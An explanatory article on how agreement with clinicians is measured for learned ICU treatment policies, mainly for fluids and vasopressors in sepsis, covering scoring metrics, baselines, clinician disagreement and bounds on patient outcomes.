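# What agreement with clinicians shows about the safety of learned treatment policies in intensive care and on hospital wards

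## Hospital records, learned treatment policies and the meaning of "safe"

A learned treatment policy is a computer rule that takes what hospital staff know about a patient at a given time and returns a treatment choice, such as a volume of fluid, a dose of a blood-pressure drug or a ventilator setting. Researchers derive these rules from the records of past patients, most often patients in intensive care. They can seldom test a new rule on patients, so they report how often its choices agree with the ones clinicians made. Readers tend to take high agreement as a sign that the policy is safe. Whether it is such a sign depends on how researchers derived the policy and which meaning of "safe" readers have in mind.

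### What the records contain

Intensive care units (ICUs) treat patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail, and their staff record measurements frequently. The best-known public database of these records is MIMIC-III, which covers one Boston teaching hospital from 2001 to 2012. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports 38,597 adult patients and 53,423 ICU stays, with a mean of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory results per hospital admission. Nurses verified vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure about once an hour. The database also holds drip rates, fluid balances, procedures, free-text notes, billing codes and dates of death, including those after discharge.

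Records from ordinary wards are less detailed than those from intensive care. MIMIC-IV, the successor database from the same hospital, covers both settings. In *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) plotted one patient's hospitalisation, which has laboratory results throughout but frequent vital signs only for the days in the ICU. For drugs outside the ICU, one table lists what doctors ordered and another lists what nurses gave, confirmed by scanning barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband. The hospital introduced barcode scanning between 2014 and 2016, so for earlier ward patients a researcher may have only the order, with no proof that anyone carried it out. The current release, described by Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) in *MIMIC-IV*, covers 2008 to 2022 and contains 546,028 hospitalisations and 94,458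 ICU stays.

Both MIMIC databases reflect the habits of one hospital. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database, a freely available multi-center database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes a broader collection of 200,859 unit stays in 2014 and 2015, drawn from 208 American hospitals that used a remote-monitoring service run by Philips. However, the records are uneven across hospitals. Only 152 of the 208 have any entries in the table of drug infusions, where a researcher would look for the dose of a blood-pressure drug.

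### Why sepsis became the standard test

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. In its worst form, septic shock, blood pressure falls dangerously low and the tissues run short of oxygen. Doctors respond mainly with intravenous fluids, which fill the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too much of either is harmful, and nobody has established the right balance. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) gave the lack of a universally agreed treatment as a reason for turning to computers.

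That uncertainty is useful for machine learning because doctors who disagree give different doses to similar patients, which leaves some variation in the record to learn from. The doses are also numbers, the decision recurs many times in a stay, and the database includes the most important outcome, death. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) found 21 studies from 2010 to 2019 that applied reinforcement learning to intensive care, 16 of them about drug dosing.

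Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) set the pattern with the AI Clinician, which they built from MIMIC-III and described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They released their code, and in a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), they noted that well over a dozen preprints had reused their sepsis dataset by March 2019. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) still follows the 2018 data pipeline, and *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) uses ICU-Sepsis, a ready-made test environment that other researchers derived from MIMIC-III. Much of what the field knows about learned treatment policies therefore concerns one pair of drugs in one hospital, at least a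 decade ago.

### One patient, four hours at a time

Suppose a 70-year-old woman with pneumonia reaches the ICU at 08:00. Her mean arterial pressure is 58 mmHg, where guidelines recommend at least 65, and her blood lactate is raised, a sign that her tissues lack oxygen. These measurements, together with her age, other illnesses and previous treatment, make up her *state*. Over the next four hours, her doctors give her 500 ml of fluid and run norepinephrine at up to 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute. That pair of doses is the *action*. At noon her pressure is 67 and her lactate has fallen a little, so she is in a new state, and her doctors choose another action.

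Her *stay* is the whole sequence of states and actions, with its final outcome. The *reward* is a number researchers assign to what happens to her. In the AI Clinician it is +100 if she is alive 90 days after admission and −100 if she is dead, with no reward for a better blood pressure or a shorter stay. A *policy* is a rule that gives a treatment choice for every state she might be in. The *clinician policy* is the pattern of choices doctors actually made, usually expressed as probabilities. If her 08:00 state occurs 200 times in the record and doctors chose the same pair of doses she received in 50 of those cases, the clinician policy assigns that pair a probability of 0.25 in that state.

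Komorowski and colleagues extracted 48 variables from each of 17,083 MIMIC-III admissions of adults with sepsis, covering the period from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. They divided this period into four-hour blocks, giving at most 18 decisions per stay. Within each block, they averaged repeated measurements such as heart rate and added up quantities such as urine output. They excluded patients from whom doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life and a policy meant to do so should not be trained on their choices.

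Next they reduced the states. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks of the training patients into 750 groups with similar measurements, and from then on every patient in a group counted as being in the same state. They reduced the doses too. Each drug got five levels, one for "none" and four for the quartiles of the doses that doctors had given:

| Level | Fluid in four hours (ml) | Highest vasopressor dose (micrograms/kg/min of norepinephrine or equivalent) |
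|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

Five levels of each drug make 25 possible actions. The woman's first block is level 4 for fluid and level 3 for vasopressor. Giving her 190 ml of fluid would have counted as the same action as giving her 500 ml.

With states and actions in place, the researchers counted how often each action in each state led to each following state, and turned the counts into probabilities. That let them compute the value of any action *a* in any state *s*, meaning the total reward to expect after it:

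Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × V(s′)]

T is the probability of moving to the next state s′, R is the reward on arriving there, V is the value of continuing from there under the policy, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The factor 0.99 discounts later rewards slightly, so survival at the end of a full 18-block stay counts for about 84 points at the first block. The computer started with a random policy, calculated the values, switched every state to its highest-valued action, and repeated the last two steps until the policy stopped changing. The result was a table of 750 rows, each with one recommended pair of doses. The researchers built 500 of these tables from different clusterings and chose among them by estimating from the records how patients would have fared under each, a technique called off-policy evaluation.

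Each entry is based on less data than the size of the database suggests. Training used 13,666 admissions, 80 per cent of the total, and Komorowski and colleagues, in their 2019 reply, put the average stay at a little over 14 blocks. That makes roughly 197,000 recorded decisions, spread over 750 × 25 = 18,750 combinations of state and action, or about ten per combination. Doctors strongly favour some doses over others, so many combinations will have had far fewer.

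### Copying clinicians or maximising reward

There are two main ways to learn a policy from such data. *Behaviour cloning* trains a model to predict the clinician's recorded action, which it treats as the right answer, and doesn't use outcomes. *Offline reinforcement learning* uses the same records to find the policy with the highest expected reward, without treating any new patients. The AI Clinician was developed with this second method.

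Suppose the record holds 100 patients in the same state. Doctors gave 70 of them dose A, and 49 survived; they gave 28 dose B, and 21 survived; they gave two dose C, and both survived. If each survival scores +100 and each death −100, the average rewards are 40 for A, 50 for B and 100 for C. Behaviour cloning picks A because doctors gave it most often, while naive reward maximisation picks C because it has the highest average, even though that average comes from only two patients.

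The pull towards C is the field's central technical difficulty. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* that imitation reproduces practice without improving on it, while maximisation drifts towards the treatments that are hardest to verify from the records. Designers of offline reinforcement learning respond by keeping the policy close to what clinicians did. Some methods subtract a penalty from the value of rarely recorded actions, others restrict the policy itself, and others never compute a value for an action that is missing from the data. Komorowski and colleagues used a cruder method, discarding any transition that occurred fewer than five times. That rule would remove C from the example, and the computer would recommend B. Even that choice is uncertain, because a difference of five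 percentage points with only 28 patients on one side is well within chance, and doctors may have kept B for patients who were less ill in some way the record omits (unmeasured confounding).

Pei and colleagues combine the two families. They train a language model by behaviour cloning to propose doses, then use a separate model, trained on outcomes, to choose among them. They keep the four-hour blocks and a grid of 25 actions.

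Papers of both kinds therefore report agreement with clinicians. For behaviour cloning, agreement on stays the model has not seen is the test of whether training worked. For offline reinforcement learning, the reasons are more mixed. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, gives one of them: nobody can test the policy on live patients, so agreement is used as a substitute. Wanjari compared a standard algorithm, which matched the clinician's choice in 69 per cent of cases, with a variant that penalises unfamiliar actions, which matched it in 64 per cent. In Wanjari's judgement, the standard algorithm had collapsed into behaviour cloning. Agreement is partly a product of the training method, since a designer can expect to raise the figure by keeping the policy closer to recorded actions. The same paper reports how far the policy's doses are from the clinicians' doses under the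 heading "Safety".

### Four claims that "safe" can stand for

That heading is a typical example of how loosely the word "safe" is used. A hospital told that a policy is safe could reasonably take this to mean any of the following.

1. *No worse than present care on average.* If the policy's choices replaced the doctors' choices across a whole population of patients, no more of them would die. Komorowski and colleagues had this sense in mind when they wrote of "statistical safety": among their 500 candidates they chose the policy whose estimated average reward had the highest lower confidence bound.

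2. *No rare catastrophic recommendation.* The policy never, or almost never, proposes something that would gravely injure the patient in front of it, such as stopping vasopressors in deep shock or pouring litres of fluid into someone with a failing heart. The same researchers reached for this sense too when they limited the AI Clinician to frequently observed actions "to increase the safety of the model". The limit is looser than it sounds. Komorowski and colleagues, in 2019, reported that in 513 of the 750 states doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time, which leaves 237 states in which they chose it at most one time in twenty. And a dose that is common in a state can still be wrong for one patient whom the clustering has put there.

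3. *Safe when clinicians may override it.* The policy only advises, and staff catch its errors. This is a claim about doctors and software together, and it fails if the advice changes what doctors would otherwise have done in the cases where it is bad. Advice does move them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, had 86 intensive care doctors prescribe for patients on a screen, and found that seeing an AI suggestion shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour. Over a four-hour block that is 360 ml, enough to cross a level or two of the AI Clinician's grid.

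4. *Safe when acting alone.* The software sets the doses itself, with no one in between. The creators of the AI Clinician never claimed this. In their 2019 reply they called it "nowhere near ready" for such use.

Some of these claims can be true of a policy while others are false. In the AI Clinician's cohort, 18.9 per cent of patients died within 90 days, or 1,890 in every 10,000. A policy that prevented 100 of those deaths but caused 20 new ones through occasional absurd doses would reduce the total to 1,810. It would beat present care on average and still make catastrophic recommendations. If the absurd doses are obvious, an alert doctor will refuse them, so the policy may be safe under supervision but unsafe alone. If they look plausible, supervision may help very little.

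A policy is *beneficial* if patients do better with it than without it. A program that copied doctors perfectly would leave the figure at 1,890. It would be no worse than present care, but it wouldn't help patients, except perhaps by saving doctors some time. The imagined policy with the absurd doses is beneficial on average, but few hospitals would call it safe.

Suppose a hospital receives a policy for fluids and vasopressors and is told only that, on stays held back from training, the policy chose the same action as the clinician 80 per cent of the time. Any such measure of agreement, whether based on exact matches or the distance between doses, is an action-matching score. Which of the four safety claims does a high score support, and does it support the claim of benefit at all?

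## Computing an action-matching score and choosing its baselines

A policy that never changes a dose will match clinicians 80 per cent of the time if they left the dose alone in four out of five recorded decisions. A policy that responds closely to each patient's condition can get the same score. To tell the two apart, a reader has to know how the researchers counted a match and what a trivial rule would have scored on the same decisions. It also helps to know how often clinicians agree with each other.

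### One accuracy, three policies

Suppose a record holds 1,000 hourly decisions about the rate of a drip. Clinicians left the rate unchanged in 900, increased it in 60 and decreased it in 40. The simplest measure is *accuracy*, the share of decisions in which the policy's choice matches the clinician's. All three policies below have an accuracy of 90 per cent, including one that never proposes a change.

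| Policy | "No change" matched (of 900) | "Increase" matched (of 60) | "Decrease" matched (of 40) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static (always "no change") | 900 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Sluggish | 880 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 46% | 0.51 |
| Responsive | 850 | 30 | 20 | 90% | 65% | 0.65 |

*Balanced accuracy* is the share of matches for each action, averaged over the actions. For the responsive policy that is (850/900 + 30/60 + 20/40) / 3 = 0.65. With three actions, any rule that ignores the patient gets 33 per cent on average, as the static policy does. Balanced accuracy falls substantially when a policy misses changes, but only slightly when it proposes needless ones. The responsive policy proposes a change in 50 of the 900 decisions where clinicians made none. This lowers its score by less than two percentage points, even though clinicians did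 not make at least half of the changes it proposes.

*F1* penalises a policy both for choosing an action when clinicians didn't and for missing it when they did. For a single action, it is twice the number of matches, divided by the sum of the times the policy chose the action and the times clinicians did. *Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of F1 over the actions. Because it depends on which actions the mismatches involve, the table's values are calculated as if the policy chose "no change" whenever it missed a change, and its needless changes were split evenly between increases and decreases. The responsive policy's F1 for increases is then 2 × 30 / (55 + 60) = 0.52.

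Both averages treat all mismatches alike, so lowering a drip that the clinician raised counts the same as leaving it unchanged. They also give the 40 decreases as much total weight as the 900 unchanged rates, so four extra matches among the decreases raise balanced accuracy by more than three points. A difference of that size between two policies may be due to chance.

The score also depends on what counts as one decision. *ALPACA* (2026) describes a model trained to imitate prescribing records in Alzheimer's disease, which decides on 17 drugs at once. The model matched clinicians on 91 per cent of individual drugs but on the whole combination in only 19.9 per cent of cases. That is about what would be expected if mismatches on different drugs were independent, since 0.91 to the power of 17 is 0.20. Micro-F1, which pools all the drugs before calculating, was 0.487, but macro-F1 was 0.104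 because the model under-predicted rare drugs.

### Measures that use probabilities and doses

Many policies give a probability for each action. The *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC) measures how well those probabilities rank decisions. For the action "increase", it is the chance that the policy gives a higher probability of an increase to a randomly chosen decision where the clinician increased the rate than to one where the clinician did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC involves no cut-off, so it does not show how many false alarms a policy would produce in use. With 60 increases among 1,000 decisions, a policy with an AUROC of 0.90 could have a cut-off that flags 47 of the 60 increases and 141 of the other 940 decisions, so three in four flags would be false.

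When AUROC is averaged over several actions, the averaging method can affect the score more than the choice of model does. Macro-averaging calculates an AUROC for each action and takes the mean. Micro-averaging pools every pair of decision and action into one ranking, so a model can score well just by ranking common actions above rare ones. In the example above, a model that assigns 90 per cent to "no change", 6 per cent to "increase" and 4 per cent to "decrease" for every patient at every decision has a macro AUROC of 0.50 and a micro AUROC of 0.93.

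In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) cloned clinicians' fluid and vasopressor doses from MIMIC-III, with a micro AUROC of about 0.95 and a macro AUROC of about 0.8. They warn that imbalance between actions can inflate the micro figure, and they note that the field has no widely accepted standard for judging a cloned policy.

*Mean absolute dose error* is the average size of the difference between the policy's dose and the clinician's. Unlike the matching measures, it reflects how far apart the doses are. But an average can hide rare large differences. A policy that matches the clinician's dose 99 times and differs by 10 units an hour once has a mean error of 0.1 units an hour. The result also depends on which decisions are included. If each of the 100 changes in the example were 2 units an hour, the static policy would have a mean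 error of 0.2 over all decisions and 2.0 over the changes alone.

The *probability given to the clinician's action* is the average probability the policy assigned to what the clinician actually did. *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares the full set of probabilities. In a state *s* it is

KL = Σ π_c(a | s) × ln[π_c(a | s) / π(a | s)]

where π_c is the clinician policy, π is the learned policy and the sum runs over all actions. KL is zero when the two are identical and grows without limit as the policy's probability for something clinicians do approaches zero. If clinicians choose the three actions 90, 6 and 4 per cent of the time and the policy gives them 80, 12 and 8, KL is 0.037. The record holds only one action per decision, so researchers have to estimate the clinicians' probabilities with a model first. KL therefore measures the distance from that estimate, including whatever is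 wrong with it.

These measures can rank the same policies differently. Wanjari's standard algorithm for sepsis matched clinicians more often than the penalised variant and gave their actions a slightly higher probability (0.574 against 0.568), but the variant was slightly closer to them by KL divergence (0.0052 against 0.0057). In the last few steps of each stay, the variant matched 86 per cent of actions and the standard algorithm 75 per cent. For extreme actions, such as no treatment or very high doses of both drugs, both algorithms matched about 98 per cent. Wanjari treats the variant's lower overall agreement as a sign that it improves on clinicians, and its higher end-of-stay agreement as a sign of safety. Researchers have so many measures available that they can find one to favour almost any policy, so it matters whether they chose the measure before seeing the results.

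### What a trivial rule would score

The easiest baseline to beat is a policy that always chooses the most common action. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* reports that clinicians gave no vasopressor in about 85 per cent of four-hour blocks, and neither vasopressor nor fluid in about 25 per cent. If a score covered only vasopressors, an 80 per cent match would therefore be worse than never giving one. The same match would be far above the 25 per cent baseline of giving neither treatment if the score covered both.

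Repeating the previous dose is often a harder baseline to beat, because drips tend to run at the same rate for hours. Suppose the researchers had coded the 1,000 decisions above as dose levels instead of changes, and the most common level accounted for 400 of them. Repeating the last level would score 90 per cent, since clinicians left the rate unchanged 900 times. A policy with 90 per cent accuracy would therefore do no better than this rule, even though it would more than double the 40 per cent scored by always choosing the most common level. A learned policy can easily learn to repeat the last dose, because its inputs often include earlier doses. For example, the network that Sun and Tang use to summarise a patient's state takes in all the previous actions of the stay.

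Comparing a complex model with a simple regression shows how much the complexity adds. For a vasopressor, the regression might use the current dose, blood pressure, lactate and urine output, and be trained and tested on the same patient stays as the learned policy. If it matches clinicians' decisions as often as a deep network does, the network has probably learned little more than to raise the dose when blood pressure is low. A hospital might then prefer the regression, because its staff can read every coefficient.

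Older papers rarely made these comparisons. In *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues (2023) reported that their policy agreed with clinicians on daily corticosteroid doses in sepsis 63 per cent of the time in training and 59 per cent on test data. They compared this with choosing at random among five dose levels, which would give about 20 per cent agreement. But clinicians gave no corticosteroid on 52 per cent of the test days, so always withholding the drug would have scored within seven points of the policy.

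### How dose levels and time steps raise the score

Researchers have to decide when two doses count as the same, and a looser definition gives the same policy a higher score. In *Reinforcement learning assisted oxygen therapy for COVID-19 patients under intensive care*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2021) compared oxygen flow rates that ranged only from 0 to 60 litres a minute. They reported that their policy agreed with physicians 44 per cent of the time when rates within 10 litres a minute of each other counted as consistent, and 29 per cent of the time when the limit was 5 litres a minute.

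Wider dose levels make it easier for a policy to match the clinician, and two papers with the same number of levels can differ greatly in how wide those levels are. Sun and Tang use a grid of 25 actions like the AI Clinician's, but their fluid levels break at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 ml per four hours instead of 50, 180 and 530 ml. If a clinician gives 40 ml and the policy recommends 450 ml, the two doses are two levels apart on the AI Clinician's grid but fall in the same level on Sun and Tang's. Wide levels also raise the score of a baseline that always picks the most common action. Three-quarters of the non-zero fluid doses in the AI Clinician's data were about 530 ml or less, so most of them would fall into Sun and Tang's lowest non-zero level.

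Both short and long time steps can raise an action-matching score. Short steps produce many decisions in which nothing changes. Suppose clinicians adjust a drip six times during a 48-hour stay. With hourly steps, a policy that always repeats the previous rate matches 41 of 47 decisions, or 87 per cent. With four-hour steps, it matches only five of 11, or 45 per cent, if each adjustment shows up in a different block. Long steps hide disagreement about timing. If a clinician gives 500 ml of fluid at 09:00 and the policy would have given it at 11:00, this counts as two mismatches in hourly steps but as a match in a single block from 08:00 to noon. Errors in the recorded times add to the problem.

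Sun and Tang tested time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 ICU stays. Macro AUROC was 0.77, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.78, while micro AUROC stayed between 0.94 and 0.95. The conventional four-hour step had the highest macro AUROC, but by a small margin. AUROC measures ranking, and exact agreement may be more sensitive to the step. A baseline calculated with the same levels and step is the best protection, because whatever makes matching easier for the policy usually makes it easier for the baseline too.

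### The ceiling set by disagreement among clinicians

If clinicians treat identical patients differently, no policy can match them perfectly. A policy that always chooses the same action in a given state can match at most the share of clinicians who chose the most common action there. Its highest possible accuracy is the average of that share over all states, weighted by how often each state occurs.

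In the earlier example of 100 patients in the same state, of whom 70 received dose A, 28 dose B and two dose C, the ceiling is 70 per cent. Two clinicians picked at random would agree 57 per cent of the time (0.70² + 0.28² + 0.02² = 0.57). A policy can therefore agree with clinicians more often than they agree with each other by always choosing A, which requires no knowledge that clinicians lack.

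By the same sum, a policy that reproduced the 70, 28 and 2 per cent exactly would give the clinician's action an average probability of 0.57, and its top choice would match the clinician's 70 per cent of the time. Wanjari's standard algorithm scores almost the same, at 0.57 and 69 per cent. A very good copy of divided clinicians would produce these scores, but so could a mediocre copy of clinicians who mostly agree. The tiny KL divergence makes the first explanation more likely, provided that the estimate of the clinician policy is sound.

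#### Evidence from records

*How Consistent Are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how predictable clinicians are in sepsis. Park and colleagues used hourly records of 33,779 patients from MIMIC-IV and the eICU database to train transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The models predicted fluid and vasopressor doses for each of the next six hours from a patient's current state. R², the share of the variation in doses explained by a model, was low for both drugs, markedly lower for fluids, and declined after several hours. Park and colleagues suggest that the two differ because vasopressor doses are more often zero or because fluid volumes depend more on the individual clinician. The models' fluid predictions also spanned a narrower range than the real doses, so the low R² for fluids may be partly due to the models.

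In a second experiment, Park and colleagues trained 81 models to predict how the severity of illness would change over 6, 12 or 18 hours. Some models received the treatments given during that time and others did not. Including the treatments made almost no difference, and shuffling the doses at testing barely changed the results. Park and colleagues conclude that clinicians' actions vary, but not enough to cause measurable differences in outcomes in these data. They acknowledge that their models may have failed to make good use of the treatment data.

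The study suggests that the ceiling on agreement with clinicians about sepsis doses is well below 100 per cent, but its results can't be used to determine the exact figure, because a low R² reflects a mixture of real disagreement among doctors, bedside observations missing from the record, and weaknesses in the model.

#### Evidence from identical cases

Showing several doctors the same patient removes the problem of missing facts. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care physicians assessed six simulated sepsis patients in a mock ICU with a mannequin, a monitor, a chart and a nurse. Before they saw any computer advice, the physicians chose widely varying fluid and vasopressor doses for the same patient. The spread differed between cases, and it may be somewhat exaggerated because the experiment asked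 for hourly rates, whereas ICU doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the dose.

Advice can also change how much doctors differ from one another. In the earlier screen-based experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, recommending more than the doctors' usual dose made their prescriptions vary more, and recommending less made them vary less. A ceiling estimated from old records may therefore not apply once a policy is in use.

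Agreement also depends on the type of decision. *Mechanical ventilation and clinical practice heterogeneity in intensive care units*, an older survey, gave the same written cases to 396 French and Swiss physicians and measured their disagreement with an index that runs from 0, when all give the same answer, to 1, when answers are evenly spread. The average across centres was 0.50, which for a question with two possible answers corresponds to a split of about 85 to 15. The index was 0.18 for the choice of ventilation mode and 0.38 for the volume of each breath in patients with severe lung injury. A policy for ventilator modes should therefore match clinicians more often than an equally good policy for breath volumes. Individual doctors are also not always consistent with themselves, a problem covered in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a review of unwanted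 variation in medical judgement.

The highest achievable matching score rises if the policy's input includes the previous dose, because that dose partly reflects the treating clinician's habits. Two doctors may prefer different fluid rates, yet each may be predictable from one hour to the next. A score well above the agreement between doctors on identical cases is therefore not necessarily an error, but it needs an explanation. The policy may be copying the current dose, each dose level may cover a very wide range, or the input may include information from after the decision.

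### Two imitation studies from 2026

In *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate how clinicians treated children on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs by adding oxygen to the blood outside the body. They used records of 78 children from one hospital in Dallas, averaging 215 hours each. For every hour, the model predicted "increase", "decrease" or "same" for each of four quantities, first estimating whether a change would occur and then its direction.

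The researchers used leave-one-out testing. They trained each model on 77 children, tested it on the remaining child, and repeated this until every child had been the test case. No model was tested on hours from a child it had been trained on, which matters because neighbouring hours are very similar. This method doesn't test whether the policy would work in another hospital. The roughly 16,800 hours of data also don't amount to 16,800 independent decisions, because they come from only 78 children.

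Because most hours were "same", Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues warn that plain accuracy can mislead, and they use balanced accuracy and macro-F1. They compared TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance on many artificial data tables, with two established methods, boosted decision trees and a conventional neural network. The paper, which plots the scores as bar charts and gives the ranking in words, reports that TabPFN had the highest average balanced accuracy and macro-F1 for most of the four quantities. TabPFN also had the lowest *expected calibration error*, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. But a model can be well calibrated without distinguishing between patients. The model in the earlier example that gave every patient 90, 6 and 4 per cent would be perfectly calibrated.

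The more serious difficulty is what the study counts as an action. The records did not list interventions, so the researchers inferred them from hourly changes in the four quantities. Staff directly control only one of these, the concentration of oxygen supplied. The other three are the child's oxygen saturation and the pressures of oxygen and carbon dioxide in the arterial blood. A rise of more than 25 mmHg in arterial oxygen counts as a clinician's "increase", but it could also happen because the child's lungs recovered. For those three quantities, a high score may show that the model predicts the child's physiology rather than the staff's decisions.

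Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues claim that TabPFN is a "strong clinician-behavior baseline" for decision support and that imitation learning is a promising tool for it. The comparison supports TabPFN as the best of three methods at this task, but it doesn't show how much any of them improves on repeating the last setting. The study's group, the Starling Lab, says on its project page that future work includes testing whether disagreement between the model and clinicians is associated with worse outcomes, such as neurological injury.

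*Insulin4RL* avoids the problem of inferred actions, because its source, MIMIC-IV, records insulin rates directly. Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, assembled 376,310 decisions about insulin drips in 12,209 ICU patients. Instead of fixed time steps, they placed a decision at every blood glucose measurement, since that is when a clinician would be most likely to ask for advice. A change in the drip rate of less than 0.25 units an hour counted as doing nothing. They split the data by patient and trained a behaviour-cloning model, with these results on the validation patients:

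| Clinician's action | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | AUROC | 0.824 |
| Stop the infusion | AUROC | 0.942 |
| Decrease the rate | AUROC | 0.912 |
| Increase the rate | AUROC | 0.897 |
| Size of the dose | Mean absolute error | 0.611 units per hour |

Reporting the score for each action separately is good practice because high scores on easy actions can otherwise hide low scores on hard ones. Frost and Harris suggest that "do nothing" scored lowest because clinicians differ more about when to leave a drip unchanged. That is plausible, but the cut-off may also contribute, because a change of 0.2 units an hour counts as doing nothing and a change of 0.3 counts as an action, although the two decisions are almost the same.

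The dose error of 0.611 units an hour is larger than the smallest change the model can choose, which is 0.5. The paper gives no error for a rule that leaves the rate unchanged, so readers can't tell how much of the precision comes from learning. Frost and Harris also removed changes of more than 5.5 units an hour to limit models to safer adjustments. The test therefore excludes the clinicians' largest interventions, where a policy's worst errors may well occur.

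Their claim is narrower than the ECMO study's. They trained the clone to check whether the dataset contains enough signal to learn from, and the AUROCs are good evidence that it does. They do not present the score as proof that the policy is safe.

### What must accompany a reported score

Someone who receives an action-matching score should ask for the following before relying on it.

- A table of the policy's choices against the clinicians' choices, with the number of decisions in each cell. Accuracy, balanced accuracy and macro-F1 all follow from it.
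- The definition of a match, with the boundaries of every dose level, any tolerance and the length of the time step, and the score under at least one stricter definition.
- The rule for including decisions, with the number of exclusions and the reasons for them. If the researchers inferred the actions, they should show how often the inference agrees with a record of what staff actually did.
- The scores of the commonest action, the previous dose and a simple regression on the same test decisions.
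- For policies that choose doses, the direction of the errors and the size of the largest ones, in clinical units.
- The way the researchers separated training from test data (by patient, hospital or period), and whether they used the test patients to choose the model's settings.
- A margin of error calculated by resampling whole patients, because hundreds of decisions from one patient are not independent.
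- An estimate of how often clinicians agree with each other on the same kind of decision, preferably from identical cases.
- The results for every measure the researchers calculated, with a note of which one they chose in advance as the main measure.

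## What a high score implies about patient outcomes

The strongest argument for judging policies by agreement is that we already know the results of clinicians' decisions. In the AI Clinician's cohort, 18.9 per cent of patients died within 90 days. If a policy had made exactly the same choices as the doctors, the same patients would have died. We can conclude this without knowing how the body responds to fluids or which doctors were right.

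Real policies match clinicians only some of the time, so the argument must also apply to inexact copies. It holds for near-perfect ones, but only when agreement is much higher than researchers usually report.

### The first-disagreement bound

Suppose a patient's doctors make H decisions during her stay. At each decision, the policy is given the information recorded up to that moment, and its choice is noted but not acted on. If the policy and the doctors agree on the first decision, the patient gets the same treatment whichever of them is in charge, so she reaches the second decision in the same condition. Her care is identical in this way until the first disagreement. If they never disagree, she has the same outcome under the policy as under her doctors.

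Only stays with at least one disagreement can end differently. In the worst case, all of those patients survived under their doctors and would have died under the policy. Hence

|S_policy − S_clinicians| ≤ D ≤ H × e

where S is the share of patients who survive, D is the share of stays with at least one disagreement, and e is the share of single decisions on which the policy and the clinician disagree. The second inequality holds because H × e is the average number of disagreements per stay, and every stay counted in D has at least one.

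In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove a bound that holds for any reward. A policy's average reward is lower than the expert's by at most the range of the reward times the probability that the two disagree at least once during a stay. The range is 1 if survival counts as 1 and death as 0, and 200 on the AI Clinician's scale from −100 to +100.

Researchers can narrow the bound by looking at how the stays ended in which the policy and the doctors disagreed. Suppose 811 of 1,000 patients survived. The policy agreed with the doctors throughout 900 stays, and 740 of those patients survived. In the other 100 stays, 71 patients survived and 29 died. Under the policy, at worst the 71 would also have died, and at best the 29 would also have survived. Survival under the policy therefore lies between 74.0 and 84.0 per cent, compared with 81.1 per cent under the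 doctors.

This reasoning comes from the econometrician Charles Manski. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) applies it to a single yes-or-no treatment, where the analyst fills in every unknown outcome with the worst possible value and then with the best. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues also study single decisions in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024). They show that comparing a new policy directly with current practice can cancel some of the uncertainty where the two agree, which gives a narrower interval than bounding each policy separately.

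### Why hidden factors do not break it

The bound holds even if the record omits something that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Such unmeasured confounding undermines most other conclusions from hospital data. Suppose a doctor gave less fluid because she heard crackles in the patient's lungs, and nobody wrote this down. If the policy chose the same volume, the patient's treatment would not change, so the doctor's reason makes no difference. If the policy chose another volume, the bound already allows for the worst outcome, so nobody has to estimate what that volume would have done.

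Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, prove a closely related result for a fixed plan of treatment. They give an interval for the plan's average outcome. Its width, as a fraction of the range of possible outcomes, equals the share of stays that departed from the plan. The interval is valid whatever the hidden factors are, and no narrower one is possible without further assumptions. They used it to test a physiology simulator against the first four hours of 11,677 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III, and note that such intervals tend to be wide for long sequences of treatment.

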